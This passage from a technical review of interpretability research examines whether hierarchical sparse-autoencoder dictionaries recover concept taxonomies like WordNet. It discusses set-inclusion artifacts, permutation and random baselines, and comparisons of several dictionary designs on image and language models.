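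$$p \cdot c = \frac{n\,d}{N\,n} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad p \cdot p = \frac{N\,d}{N^2} = \frac{d}{N}$$

The two products are equal regardless of what the words mean, so a right angle estimated from full word lists is not evidence of a semantic hierarchy.

Park and colleagues therefore broke the set inclusion by estimating each synset's vector from 70% of its words, drawn independently for each synset. A word used for "mammal" might then not be used for "animal". The real vectors stayed at a right angle, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, which is about nine times the typical magnitude for random vectors. Park and colleagues concluded that the right angle does reflect meaning.

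The figure of −0.2 is close to what sampling alone would produce. With independent samples, *p* · *c* still averages *d*/*N*, but *p* · *p* rises to *d*/(0.7*N*) because the parent's mean now includes fewer words. This makes *p* · (*c* − *p*) negative. If the child has 40% of the parent's words, the cosine is about −0.21. The effect is much smaller for real vectors when the words in a list share a strong common direction, because different random samples of animal words then have nearly the same mean.

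### What remains disputed

The reply answers the claim that meaningless vectors would pass every version of the test, but it doesn't establish how much the right angle adds to the earlier finding that the words under a synset share a direction. Discriminant analysis seeks a parent vector whose inner product with every word in the parent's list is nearly the same. If it succeeds, the average inner product will also be nearly the same for any large enough subset of those words. An invented child of "animal", such as animals whose English names have an even number of letters, would therefore probably show the right angle too.

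A control for this would keep each parent's words but assign them to its children at random. If these random children passed the right-angle test as often as WordNet's, the test would show that the model groups animal words together, but not that it divides them into mammals, birds and fish.

Similarity between siblings is more informative than similarity between parents and children, because siblings mostly have different words, so set inclusion can't easily explain why their vectors are alike. Park and colleagues found that synsets close together in WordNet, such as two children of the same parent, had similar vectors. After they shuffled the output vectors, parents and children still had similar vectors because their word lists overlapped, but siblings no longer did.

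The two sides also disagreed about a claim that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. The critics showed that nonsense categories do this too, as expected, since almost any few points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex. Park and colleagues replied that their theory predicts, more specifically, that each category's words cluster at its own corner, although in practice the words were somewhat spread out.

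Even if a right angle passed every control, the controls would not explain why it arises. Nava and Wyart repeated the test with independent samples and came close to the same result using only a simple model of how often words occur together.

The issue also affects a newer paper, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 44 vision and language models and represented each class by the average of its members' activations. At every layer, the difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent. The cosine between parent and child averaged about 0.72, and the differences of two siblings from their parent had a cosine of about −0.30.

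The blegg example has the same three features. The cosine between *a* and *p* is 0.58, *a* − *p* is perpendicular to *p*, and *a* − *p* has a cosine of −0.5 with *b* − *p*. If *k* siblings have perpendicular vectors of equal length and the parent is their mean, the cosine between two siblings' differences from the parent is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.33 for four siblings. If the parent's average includes its children's members, the three findings could therefore follow largely from averaging. In their main text, Shang and colleagues use randomly initialised networks as a baseline for similarity between models, but they give no such baseline for these angles.

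### Baselines for a dictionary

Set inclusion also affects comparisons between latents and a taxonomy, because every photograph of an owl is also a photograph of a bird. If researchers choose an owl latent and a bird latent using the same photographs, the two will tend to fire together on owls because of how they were chosen. To reduce this effect, researchers can choose latents for parent entries with one set of photographs and latents for child entries with another, then test the links on a third. Separate samples can also shift a score, as the figure of −0.2 shows, so the shuffled control has to use the same sampling as the real analysis.

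Several baselines are useful, and each removes a different source of agreement.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels permuted across the taxonomy | The latents, when they fire, and the taxonomy's shape | Which class has which place in the taxonomy |
| Class labels permuted within each branch | All of the above, and the broad groups | The arrangement inside each group |
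| Latents swapped at matched frequency | The recovered hierarchy's shape, and roughly how often the latent at each position fires | Which latent has which position |
| Untrained network | The inputs, the network's architecture and the method for training the dictionary | The network's learned weights |
| Random dictionary | The trained network and its activations | The dictionary's learned directions or firing patterns |

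### Permuting labels

In a permutation test, researchers randomly exchange the names of whole classes. All the owl photographs might become "trout" and all the trout photographs "hawk". They then repeat the full analysis, including the choice of thresholds and the matching of latents to entries, and record the score. If *b* of *B* permutations score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

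$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The shuffle needs to move whole classes rather than individual photographs. Suppose an owl latent fires on all 100 owl photographs and nothing else. If researchers relabel all the owls as "trout", the latent still detects one class perfectly. If they instead shuffle the labels of individual photographs among four equal classes, the latent will fire on about 25 photographs from each and seem to detect nothing. Almost any dictionary would beat this photograph-level baseline, even one whose latents recognised single classes but had no relation to the taxonomy above them.

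A small taxonomy is a weak test because a random hierarchy can often match it by chance. The seven-entry animal tree has four leaves, which can form two pairs in only three ways, depending on whether owl is paired with hawk, trout or shark. A hierarchy that pairs the leaves at random therefore has a one in three chance of matching the taxonomy perfectly. A balanced binary tree with eight leaves has 315 possible arrangements, so the chance falls to about 0.3%.

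Permuting labels across the whole taxonomy tests only whether the dictionary and the taxonomy agree at all. A dictionary that separated animals from vehicles but grouped the animals arbitrarily could easily pass. To test the lower levels, researchers can permute labels within branches, exchanging birds only with birds and fish only with fish. Like the control suggested above for Park and colleagues' right angle, this keeps the parent category intact and changes only how it is divided.

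Nava and Wyart compared the geometry of word vectors with that of small WordNet trees, using a global shuffle in which they kept the trees and exchanged the words' vectors across the vocabulary. The real vectors matched the predicted geometry substantially better than the shuffled ones, for trees of both organisms and cognition-related terms. Because the shuffle put unrelated words next to each other in a tree, the comparison shows that related words have related vectors. It is less informative about whether each word is in the right place within its branch.

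### Keeping shape and frequency fixed

A baseline should also have the same shape as the recovered hierarchy. A tree's shape can affect its score for reasons unrelated to meaning, as the flat animal hierarchy's high ancestor-pair F1 showed. Permuting class labels does not change the taxonomy's shape. If researchers instead shuffle the recovered hierarchy, they can keep its links in place and change only which latent is at each position.

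Shuffled controls should not swap latents freely, because a latent's position in the hierarchy depends partly on how often it fires. When researchers infer links from firing, a latent that fires on nearly every input can end up above almost any other.

General taxonomy entries cover more inputs than specific ones, so a hierarchy that only placed frequent latents above rare ones could still gain some agreement with the taxonomy. A shuffled control that swaps latents freely would put rare latents near the top, which removes this advantage and makes the baseline too easy to beat. Swapping only latents of similar frequency, for example those in the same frequency decile, keeps the advantage in the baseline. If the real hierarchy still scores higher, frequency alone is unlikely to be the reason.

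The same control also suits imposed hierarchies, in which a child can fire only when its parent does. In these hierarchies, only the latents' labels or inputs can show whether children have the right parents.

### Counting chance matches

For simple scores, a short calculation can show whether chance is a serious explanation before anyone runs a permutation. The earlier estimate for Olson and colleagues' latents was an upper bound, because it allowed for the largest possible number of two-class groups. If a taxonomy of 1,000 classes has only 100 such groups and each latent fires on a random pair, the expected number of perfect matches is

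$$12{,}288 \times \frac{100}{499{,}500} \approx 2.5$$

If the latents are independent, about 4% of such dictionaries would have six or more perfect matches. A handful of latents that exactly match two-class groups is therefore weak evidence.

Larger groups are much harder to match by chance. With 100 three-class groups and latents firing on random triples of classes, the expected number of perfect matches is about 0.007. One perfect match with a three-class group would be stronger evidence than several with pairs, and averaging across group sizes hides this difference.

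The calculation is only a guide, because real latents don't fire on random classes and aren't independent. Suppose 20 latents all fire on the same two classes. A permutation that makes those classes siblings produces 20 matches, while most others produce none from these latents. The average is the same as for 20 independent latents, but high counts are more common. Permuting class labels accounts for this because it doesn't change how the latents fire.

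Even a tiny p-value in a permutation test rules out only chance as the explanation for a match with the taxonomy, not visual similarity. Owls and hawks look alike, so a dictionary that grouped photographs by appearance would easily score higher with the real labels than with permuted ones.

### Untrained networks

Some agreement with the taxonomy could come from the inputs and the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned. To measure this, researchers can train a dictionary in the same way on the activations of an untrained network and repeat the comparison.

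Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for individual latents in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they tested the original untrained versions and two versions with the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. One of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each word. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

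For each dictionary, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge where the latents fired. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the random-vector control were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was clearer in the smallest models. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even if the network learned nothing, provided each word has a consistent vector for the dictionary to detect.

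However, Heap and colleagues found different kinds of latents in the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words and word pieces. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the randomised models, the spread was generally lower and did not increase with depth, and latents tended to respond to one or a few words.

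An untrained network would probably do better at the bottom of a taxonomy than at the top. It can produce a latent that fires only on the word "owl", which matches the "owl" entry very well, but a latent for "bird" has to respond to many words that look nothing alike. An average over all entries could hide this difference, so the comparison with an untrained network needs separate scores for each level.

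*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders on language models, found similarly mixed results. Probes were 94% accurate on a trained model's activations and 84% accurate on those of a randomly initialised model, and automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Much of what a probe or latent detects is evidently present in the words themselves.

The choice of untrained network affects what the baseline tests. Embeddings from a trained model may already place owls near hawks, so keeping them while randomising the later layers shows how much those layers add. Randomising everything shows the effect of all the training. Matching the size of the original weights also matters, because Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the original untrained versions did.

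Untrained networks can also show that a measure is useless for any model. Shang and colleagues found that one measure of similarity between models ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 but was just as high for randomly initialised networks. They relied instead on another measure because it was near zero for random networks and substantial for trained ones.

### Random dictionaries

The remaining possibility is that the trained network's activations are so well organised that almost any large dictionary would agree with the taxonomy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea for individual latents. They trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while preventing parts of them from learning:

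- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, but the encoder can learn when it fires.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection determines which inputs activate each latent most strongly. The firing threshold and the decoder can still learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Dictionaries with frozen parts often gave results close to those of ordinary dictionaries. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used the single best latent for each concept, such as a text's topic or language, to detect that concept. Average accuracy was 0.70 for both the ordinary dictionary and the one with a frozen decoder, and 0.65 for the one with a frozen encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the similarity partly to chance matches in large dictionaries, which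 Klotz and colleagues measured with untrained dictionaries.

The soft-frozen dictionaries came closest to the ordinary ones overall, but they are a less random baseline than the name implies. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a concept's direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen versions showed larger gaps on other tests. For example, on a test of whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city without altering others, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most sparsity settings and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62.

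The right random baseline for a hierarchy depends on how researchers obtain the links. If they infer links from which latents fire together, a frozen decoder is a poor baseline because the encoder can still learn to respond to birds or owls. A frozen encoder is better, since random projections then largely determine which latents fire together. If the links depend on the latents' directions, researchers should freeze the decoder. If the architecture imposes the hierarchy, the baseline needs the same architecture, because it will produce a tree even from random parts.

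Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Ordinary dictionaries of three types, including the nested type that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. If the same holds for real networks, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still lack most of a taxonomy's rarer entries.

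Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. evaluated latents individually, but a random dictionary that matches many individual entries may still get the links between them wrong. Researchers who report a hierarchy therefore need to run each baseline through the whole comparison, from matching to the final tree score, with the same dictionary size and sparsity and with several random seeds. The informative figure is the gap between the real score and the baseline score, along with how much the baseline varies across seeds.

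## How current hierarchical dictionaries perform

Developers of hierarchical dictionaries usually evaluate them without a human taxonomy. They test whether the recovered hierarchy behaves as a hierarchy should, for example whether parent features fire when their children do. Grandien and colleagues compared six types of dictionary this way and got less favourable results than the developers of individual dictionaries report.

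### Six dictionaries and three networks

Grandien and colleagues trained each type of dictionary on image activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google language model that also accepts images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used one vector per image. For Gemma-4, they used 280 vectors per image, one for each patch, and gave the model no text.

Each dictionary had about 6,144 latents, of which 64 fired on any one input:

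- The ordinary dictionary keeps the 64 largest strengths.
- The nested-size dictionary is the type that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones.
- The nested-sparsity dictionary reconstructs each input several times during training, first with 64 latents and then with progressively more.
- The grouped dictionary (EWG-SAE) divides its latents into separate groups and penalises firing more heavily in some groups than in others.
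- The matching-pursuit dictionary (MP-SAE) picks latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones left over.
- The H-SAE, developed by Muchane and colleagues, attaches a small dictionary of children to each general latent.

Only the H-SAE comes with parent-child links. For the others, the researchers inferred links with a rule that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues introduced in *CFM* (2026). If $a_c(x)$ is the strength of latent *c* on input *x*, the rule calculates

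$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ fires}} a_c(x)}$$

and makes *p* a parent of *c* if the result is at least 0.9. This is the share of the child's total strength that falls on inputs where the parent also fires. Suppose an owl latent has a strength of 1 on nine photographs where the bird latent fires, and a strength of 9 on one photograph where it doesn't. The bird latent is present 90% of the time, but $C_{pc}$ is only 9/18, or 0.5, so there is no link.

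The researchers then removed small isolated parts of the graph, latents with a very large number of children, and latents that fired on too few images to give a reliable estimate. This pruning affects the comparison between dictionaries because each dictionary's averages include only the latents in its graph. Without pruning, the graphs were larger but several scores were lower. The H-SAE's tree is fixed, so its averages include every latent.

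### Seven scores without a reference taxonomy

Three of the scores measure whether the images that activate the latents resemble one another in the expected way. The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues devised, applies to a single latent. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images that activate the latent strongly:

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\text{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

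Here $e(x)$ is the vector the network assigns to an image $x$, sim is the cosine between two vectors, and $\tilde a_f$ is the latent's strength rescaled from 0 to 1. In CLIP, two random images have a similarity of about 0.4, so a latent with no preference would score about 0.4.

Grandien and colleagues use this score as a stand-in for specificity, since photographs of hawks look more alike than photographs of birds in general. The hierarchical abstractness of a link is 1 if the child has the higher monosemanticity score and 0 otherwise:

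$$s_{ha}(p,c) = \mathbf{1}\big[s_m(p) < s_m(c)\big]$$

Averaged over all links, it would be 0.5 if the parents and children had random scores. Sibling similarity takes the 20 images that activate each child most strongly, averages their vectors into $\bar e_c$, and compares the averages for every pair among a parent's *n* children:

$$s_{ss}(p) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(\bar e_{c_i}, \bar e_{c_j})$$

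The other four scores measure how parents and children fire together.

| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | $s_{ai} = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | $s_{ad} = P(a_p > a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ | How often the parent is the stronger of the two when both fire |
| Refinement frequency | $s_{rf} = P(\text{a child fires} \mid a_p > 0)$ | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
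| Conditional correlation | $s_{cc} = \rho(a_p,\ \max_c a_c)$ | Whether the parent gets stronger as its strongest child does, on inputs where some child fires |

The correlation ρ is a rank correlation. Several scores are needed because a test that only checks whether latents fire would miss the soft absorption described earlier. Suppose that on three photographs an owl latent has strengths of 1, 3 and 5, and the bird latent above it has strengths of 6, 4 and 2. The bird latent fires every time, so activation implication is 1. It is the stronger latent on two of the three photographs, so dominance is 0.67. But it weakens as the owl latent strengthens, which is soft absorption, so the conditional correlation is −1.

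Dominance is the most questionable of the four. The researchers treat a latent's strength as evidence that its concept is present, so they expect the evidence for "bird" to be at least as strong as the evidence for "owl". But strength also depends on how far the network moves its activations along the latent's direction. A network could move them further for the traits that distinguish owls than for the traits owls share with other birds, and dominance would then be low even without absorption. Conditional correlation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which latent is stronger overall.

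### A check on ImageNet's own tree

Grandien and colleagues applied three of their scores to the tree of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to test whether the scores could detect a real hierarchy. They treated each class as a perfect latent that fires on all of its photographs and on nothing else. Abstractness averaged 0.94, sibling similarity 0.86 and monosemanticity 0.69.

The check confirms that abstractness tells the general end of a link from the specific end. It says little about whether a hierarchy groups the right things together, because almost any nested groups would do well. When strengths are all 0 or 1, a latent's monosemanticity score is essentially the squared length of the average of its image vectors, each scaled to length 1. If a parent consists of *k* children with equally many images and average vectors $m_1, \dots, m_k$, then

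$$\left\lVert \frac{m_1 + \dots + m_k}{k} \right\rVert^2 \le \frac{\lVert m_1 \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert m_k \rVert^2}{k}$$

whatever the children are. The parent can never score higher than its children do on average. A meaningless category of owls and fire engines would be much more varied than either class, so both of its links would pass. This is another effect of set inclusion, and a version of the ImageNet tree with its classes shuffled would probably also have high abstractness.

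Sibling similarity is the better test of grouping, since pairing owls with fire engines would lower it. But to interpret the 0.86, we would need the similarity of randomly paired ImageNet classes, which the paper doesn't give. The check did not include the four firing scores. Perfect class labels satisfy activation implication automatically and have no varying strengths to compare.

### Mostly shallow hierarchies

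The graphs differed greatly in size, but only one type of dictionary consistently produced many latents below the second level. In the table, depth 1 is the most general level, so a latent at depth 3 has at least a parent and a grandparent. Each cell gives figures for CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, in that order, each averaged over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Latents at depth 3 or more |
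|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 / 833 / 854 | 80 / 102 / 28 |
| Grouped | 974 / 465 / 1,096 | 3 / 1 / 6 |
| Nested-size | 1,012 / 428 / 639 | 2 / 0 / 14 |
| Nested-sparsity | 3,341 / 1,976 / 2,905 | 1,147 / 315 / 588 |
| Matching-pursuit | 0 / 0 / 245 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 / 6,137 / 6,137 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

WordNet's branches are much longer than this, so even a dictionary with perfect latents could not reproduce much of their depth in two levels.

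The ordinary dictionary did surprisingly well for one with no hierarchical training. On CLIP, about a third of its latents entered the graph, with high abstractness and sibling similarity. But child latents seldom fired when their parents did, and the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly related. The grouped dictionary was no better and often slightly worse. The nested-size dictionary fired more consistently, but its latents were mostly very general and its abstractness was near chance.

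The nested-sparsity dictionary had the best firing scores overall and the deepest graph, but some of that depth is doubtful. Sibling overlap was measured as the number of inputs that activate both latents divided by the number that activate either. On CLIP, about 1,700 of this dictionary's latents, or about half of those in its graph, had an overlap of more than 0.5 with their closest sibling, and most of these were at the lower levels. Specificity also differed clearly only between the first two levels. A long chain of latents can therefore contain near-duplicates where WordNet would have successively narrower concepts.

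Soft absorption appeared in every type of dictionary that produced a graph. Average conditional correlations were above zero, but each dictionary had many parents that weakened as their children strengthened. Activation implication is much less informative about the inferred graphs, because the 0.9 threshold had already excluded most links that would have failed it.

The H-SAE's design, by contrast, guarantees that parents fire with their children, but its abstractness was close to 0. In nearly every link, the child was less specific than its parent. In one example, the parent's strongest images showed kitchens and living rooms, while one child's had no recognisable theme.

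An H-SAE parent selects one child each time it fires, so its children divide its images among themselves. By the inequality above, the children would on average be at least as specific as the parent if the score did not depend on how strongly features fire. The near-zero result must therefore come largely from the firing strengths. Parents fire most strongly on images that resemble one another, but their children do not.

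None of this was apparent from how well the dictionaries reconstructed activations. On CLIP, the H-SAE left 11.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 11.0% for the ordinary dictionary. The gap was wider on DINOv2 (26.5% and 20.3%). The matching-pursuit dictionary reconstructed all three networks' activations best by this measure, with 6.1% unexplained on CLIP, but it had almost no hierarchy. Its latents rarely fire together because each one reconstructs what the others have missed.

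The researchers did obtain a graph for the matching-pursuit dictionary on CLIP when they linked latents with a different measure, which compares parent and child activation strengths on inputs where the child fires. Only 3% of the links had a parent more general than the child, and parents fired on just 12% of the inputs where their children fired. The graph still scored 0.94 on activation dominance, so a hierarchy can do well on one of the seven scores even when almost all of its links point the wrong way.

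### Reading the cophenetic correlations

Grandien and colleagues adapted the cophenetic correlation to their graphs. For every pair of leaf latents on CLIP, they correlated the depth of the lowest common ancestor with the similarity of the images that activate the two latents. The correlation was 0.25 for the nested-sparsity dictionary, 0.22 for the nested-size one, 0.19 for the ordinary one, 0.08 for the H-SAE and 0.02 for the grouped one.

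These figures compare the hierarchy with CLIP's own sense of similarity, so they are not measures of agreement with a human taxonomy. They are also less discouraging than they look. In a two-level hierarchy, a pair of latents either shares a parent or joins only at the root. If a share *q* of all pairs are siblings, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\text{siblings' average similarity} - \text{other pairs' average similarity}}{\text{standard deviation over all pairs}} \times \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

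The H-SAE has 361 parents with 16 children each, which makes 43,320 sibling pairs out of 16.7 million, or 0.26%. The square root of that fraction is about 0.05, so for the correlation to reach 0.08, siblings have to be about 1.5 standard deviations more similar than other pairs. The researchers describe the H-SAE's sibling similarity as close to random, but this calculation suggests a real difference, at least relative to the variation among pairs. The difference may still be small in absolute terms, since two randomly chosen H-SAE latents have a similarity of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with about 0.6 for the other types. Some difference is expected anyway, because siblings fire only on images that activate the same parent.

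### The H-SAE on text

Muchane and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion about the H-SAE. They designed it around Park and colleagues' account of concept geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The reconstruction follows the same pattern:

$$\hat x = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

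*K* is the set of general latents that fire, $d_j$ is the direction of general latent *j*, and $z_j$ is its strength. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation vector to a few dimensions, a small sparse autoencoder picks one child in that smaller space, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. The training loss also penalises the error left by the general latents alone, so that they don't merely act as switches for their children.

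The hierarchical dictionary was trained on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, collected while the model read Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of general latents. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption increased more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The researchers also tested for duplicate latents in different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight latents that fired most strongly at the end of each passage. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary dictionary. The other five language pairs showed similar improvements.

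These tests show that the general latents are useful, but none of them measures whether the children are more specific versions of their parents. The main evidence that they are is a set of examples. One general latent responds to marriage and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another responds to airports and has children for American airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. The researchers chose examples in which the children fired strongly, and published hundreds more in an interactive notebook. The examples show that the design can produce sensible families of latents, but not how often it does.

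### Why the verdicts on the H-SAE differ

The two groups tested versions of the H-SAE that differed in several important respects.

| | Muchane and colleagues | Grandien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text | Images |
| General latents | About 16,000 in the largest version shown | 361 |
| Children per general latent | 16 or 64 | 16 |
| General latents firing per input | 32 | 32 |
| Dimensions available to the children | 4 or 8 | 16 |
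| Evidence about parent and child meanings | Selected examples | Average over all 5,776 links |

The number of general latents may matter most. Grandien and colleagues used 361 to keep the total number of latents close to that of the other dictionaries. Because 32 of these fire on each image, the average general latent fires on about 9% of images. In the version with 16,000 general latents, the average one fires on about 0.2% of text positions. A latent for marriage or airports could easily be that rare, but few concepts apply to 9% of a varied image collection. The smaller version's general latents may therefore have combined unrelated things, leaving each one's 16 children to separate them.

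The kind of input could also contribute. An activation vector from the middle of a sentence often mainly concerns one word and its context, whereas a vector for a whole photograph covers several objects and a background. If this were the whole explanation, the H-SAE should have done better on Gemma-4, where each vector describes one patch of an image. There is some evidence that it didn't, because in all three networks, randomly chosen H-SAE latents resembled each other more than randomly chosen latents from any other dictionary did, as we would expect if many H-SAE latents responded to miscellaneous images. But Gemma-4 received no text, so this doesn't test the setting Muchane and colleagues studied.

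The difference in measurement alone can explain some of the disagreement. If one child in ten were a good refinement of its parent, a dictionary with 16,000 general latents would contain thousands of attractive examples and still have low average abstractness. To test which explanation is right, researchers could calculate abstractness for the original text dictionary and train image versions with many more general latents. Until then, the near-zero score is strong evidence against the small image version but weak evidence against the design in general.

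### A forest of features

The dictionary that Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, developed can have more than two levels. It consists of four sparse autoencoders with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on Gemma-2-2B. Each latent is assigned to the most similar latent at the next more general level, and the assignments change as training proceeds. The fifth of latents with the weakest match are left without a parent. An extra term in the training loss pulls the contribution $f_p$ of each parent towards the total contribution of its children:

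$$\Big\lVert f_p(x) - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(x) \Big\rVert^2$$

Training also occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with its children's, so that the two become interchangeable.

As a baseline, Luo and colleagues trained four separate dictionaries of the same sizes, then linked them by the same similarity rule. The mismatches in the table are cases where a parent fired without any of its children, or at least one child fired without the parent.

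| Network | Dictionary | Parent fires, given child | Child fires, given parent | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Trained together | 0.77 | 0.43 | 21.3 |
| | Linked afterwards | 0.66 | 0.34 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | Trained together | 0.35 | 0.20 | 28.7 |
| | Linked afterwards | 0.31 | 0.18 | 46.4 |

Training the levels together helped in every case, but parents still failed to fire on almost a quarter of the inputs that activated their children in Gemma-2-2B, and on about two-thirds in Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. The average link in either network would fall short of the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues used, although their measure gives more weight to inputs on which the child fires strongly. The improvement over the baseline is unsurprising, since the extra loss term directly encourages parents to fire when their children do.

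The researchers obtained more independent evidence using a language model, Qwen3-Max. They showed it texts that activated each latent in 5,000 parent-child pairs and asked whether one concept was a narrower version of the other. The share of yes answers was higher for the jointly trained dictionary than for the baseline. However, the question didn't specify which latent was supposed to be the parent, so a pair with the parent and child reversed would also have passed. The test therefore can't rule out the fault that Grandien and colleagues found in the H-SAE.

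In another of the paper's experiments, requiring every latent to have a parent raised mismatches on Gemma-2-2B from 21.3 to 24.0, and limiting parents to two children raised them to 22.8. Some latents apparently have no natural place in the tree, whereas every noun synset in WordNet except the root has at least one hypernym.

### Unrelated parents and children

The evaluations so far rely heavily on which latents fire together. Cao showed in GPT-2 that this can link unrelated latents. One latent responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Judged by joint firing, it was the parent of two latents for more specific expressions of time, but also of a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which it fired only faintly. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of all words and word pieces, so it qualified as the parent of many unrelated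 latents.

Cao therefore added a condition on the latents' directions. A linear probe learns to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and its direction $d_c^*$ stands for the child's true concept. The score for a link is

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and the parent. It is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. The time latent passed for its two genuine children and did much worse for the political one.

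This condition isn't sufficient alone either. A latent that fired on number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" more closely than the time latent did. Only the requirement that parent and child fire together ruled it out as the parent of the "Monday" latent.

Tree SAE, the dictionary in the paper, builds both conditions into training. A child can fire only if its parent does, and each level has to reconstruct the input together with the levels above it. Cao sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and counted a link as passing if the directions of both parent and child were among the five in the dictionary that best matched the child's probe. Links in Tree SAE passed substantially more often than links in ordinary, nested-size and matching-pursuit dictionaries, partly because its training loss favours links that meet this condition. Some of Tree SAE's links still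 failed the test.

Faint firing also affects the graphs that Grandien and colleagues inferred. Their rule weights each input by how strongly the child fires but ignores how strongly the parent fires, so a parent that fires faintly counts as fully present. Keeping only the 64 strongest latents removes some faint activations, and pruning removes latents with hundreds of children, but neither step would necessarily exclude a case like the political latent. One of their examples is a latent for birds in flight whose children include plants and images of the moon.

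### What human raters thought

Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to judge the links directly. They trained a nested-size dictionary with 8,192 latents on CLIP's vectors for small image patches. Patches matter to their method because "cow" and "field" often occur in the same photograph, though neither is a kind of the other. Grandien and colleagues applied the same rule to whole images for CLIP and DINOv2, where such co-occurrences are harder to avoid.

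The researchers showed online raters the images that most strongly activated each latent, with the relevant regions marked. Five raters scored each of about 1,000 latents, and more than half of the ratings were "mostly" or "completely" consistent. In a similar study of parent-child pairs, raters judged most pairs to be "mostly" or "fully" related. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge which member of each pair was more general. Among pairs with consistent and related concepts, its answers matched the dictionary's ordering 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

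This is the most direct evidence that people find such links meaningful, but "related" is a broad standard. The researchers deliberately include parts as well as kinds, so a "turtle shell" latent can sit below a "turtle" latent. Raters could reasonably call that pair fully related, although WordNet would not classify a shell as a kind of turtle. The language model also judged the direction to be wrong in about a fifth of the pairs that had passed the other checks.

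### The missing comparison with WordNet

None of the main evaluations of these language-model dictionaries scores the whole hierarchy against WordNet. Grandien and colleagues note that comparisons with a known hierarchy have typically used small synthetic datasets. Pach and colleagues and Olson and colleagues used human taxonomies, but they studied image models and scored latents rather than the links between them. It is therefore still uncertain how well a language-model dictionary would do on the direct-edge, ancestor-pair and triplet scores.

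Published examples suggest that current hierarchical dictionaries would get mixed results in a comparison with WordNet. Luo and colleagues show a latent for scientific disciplines above one for names such as "biology" and "physics", which fits an "is a kind of" relation well. Muchane and colleagues place divorce below marriage and Stanford below the Bay Area. Both links are easy to understand, but neither is an "is a kind of" relation, so the comparison would count them as errors.

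## Why agreement with WordNet is not sufficient evidence

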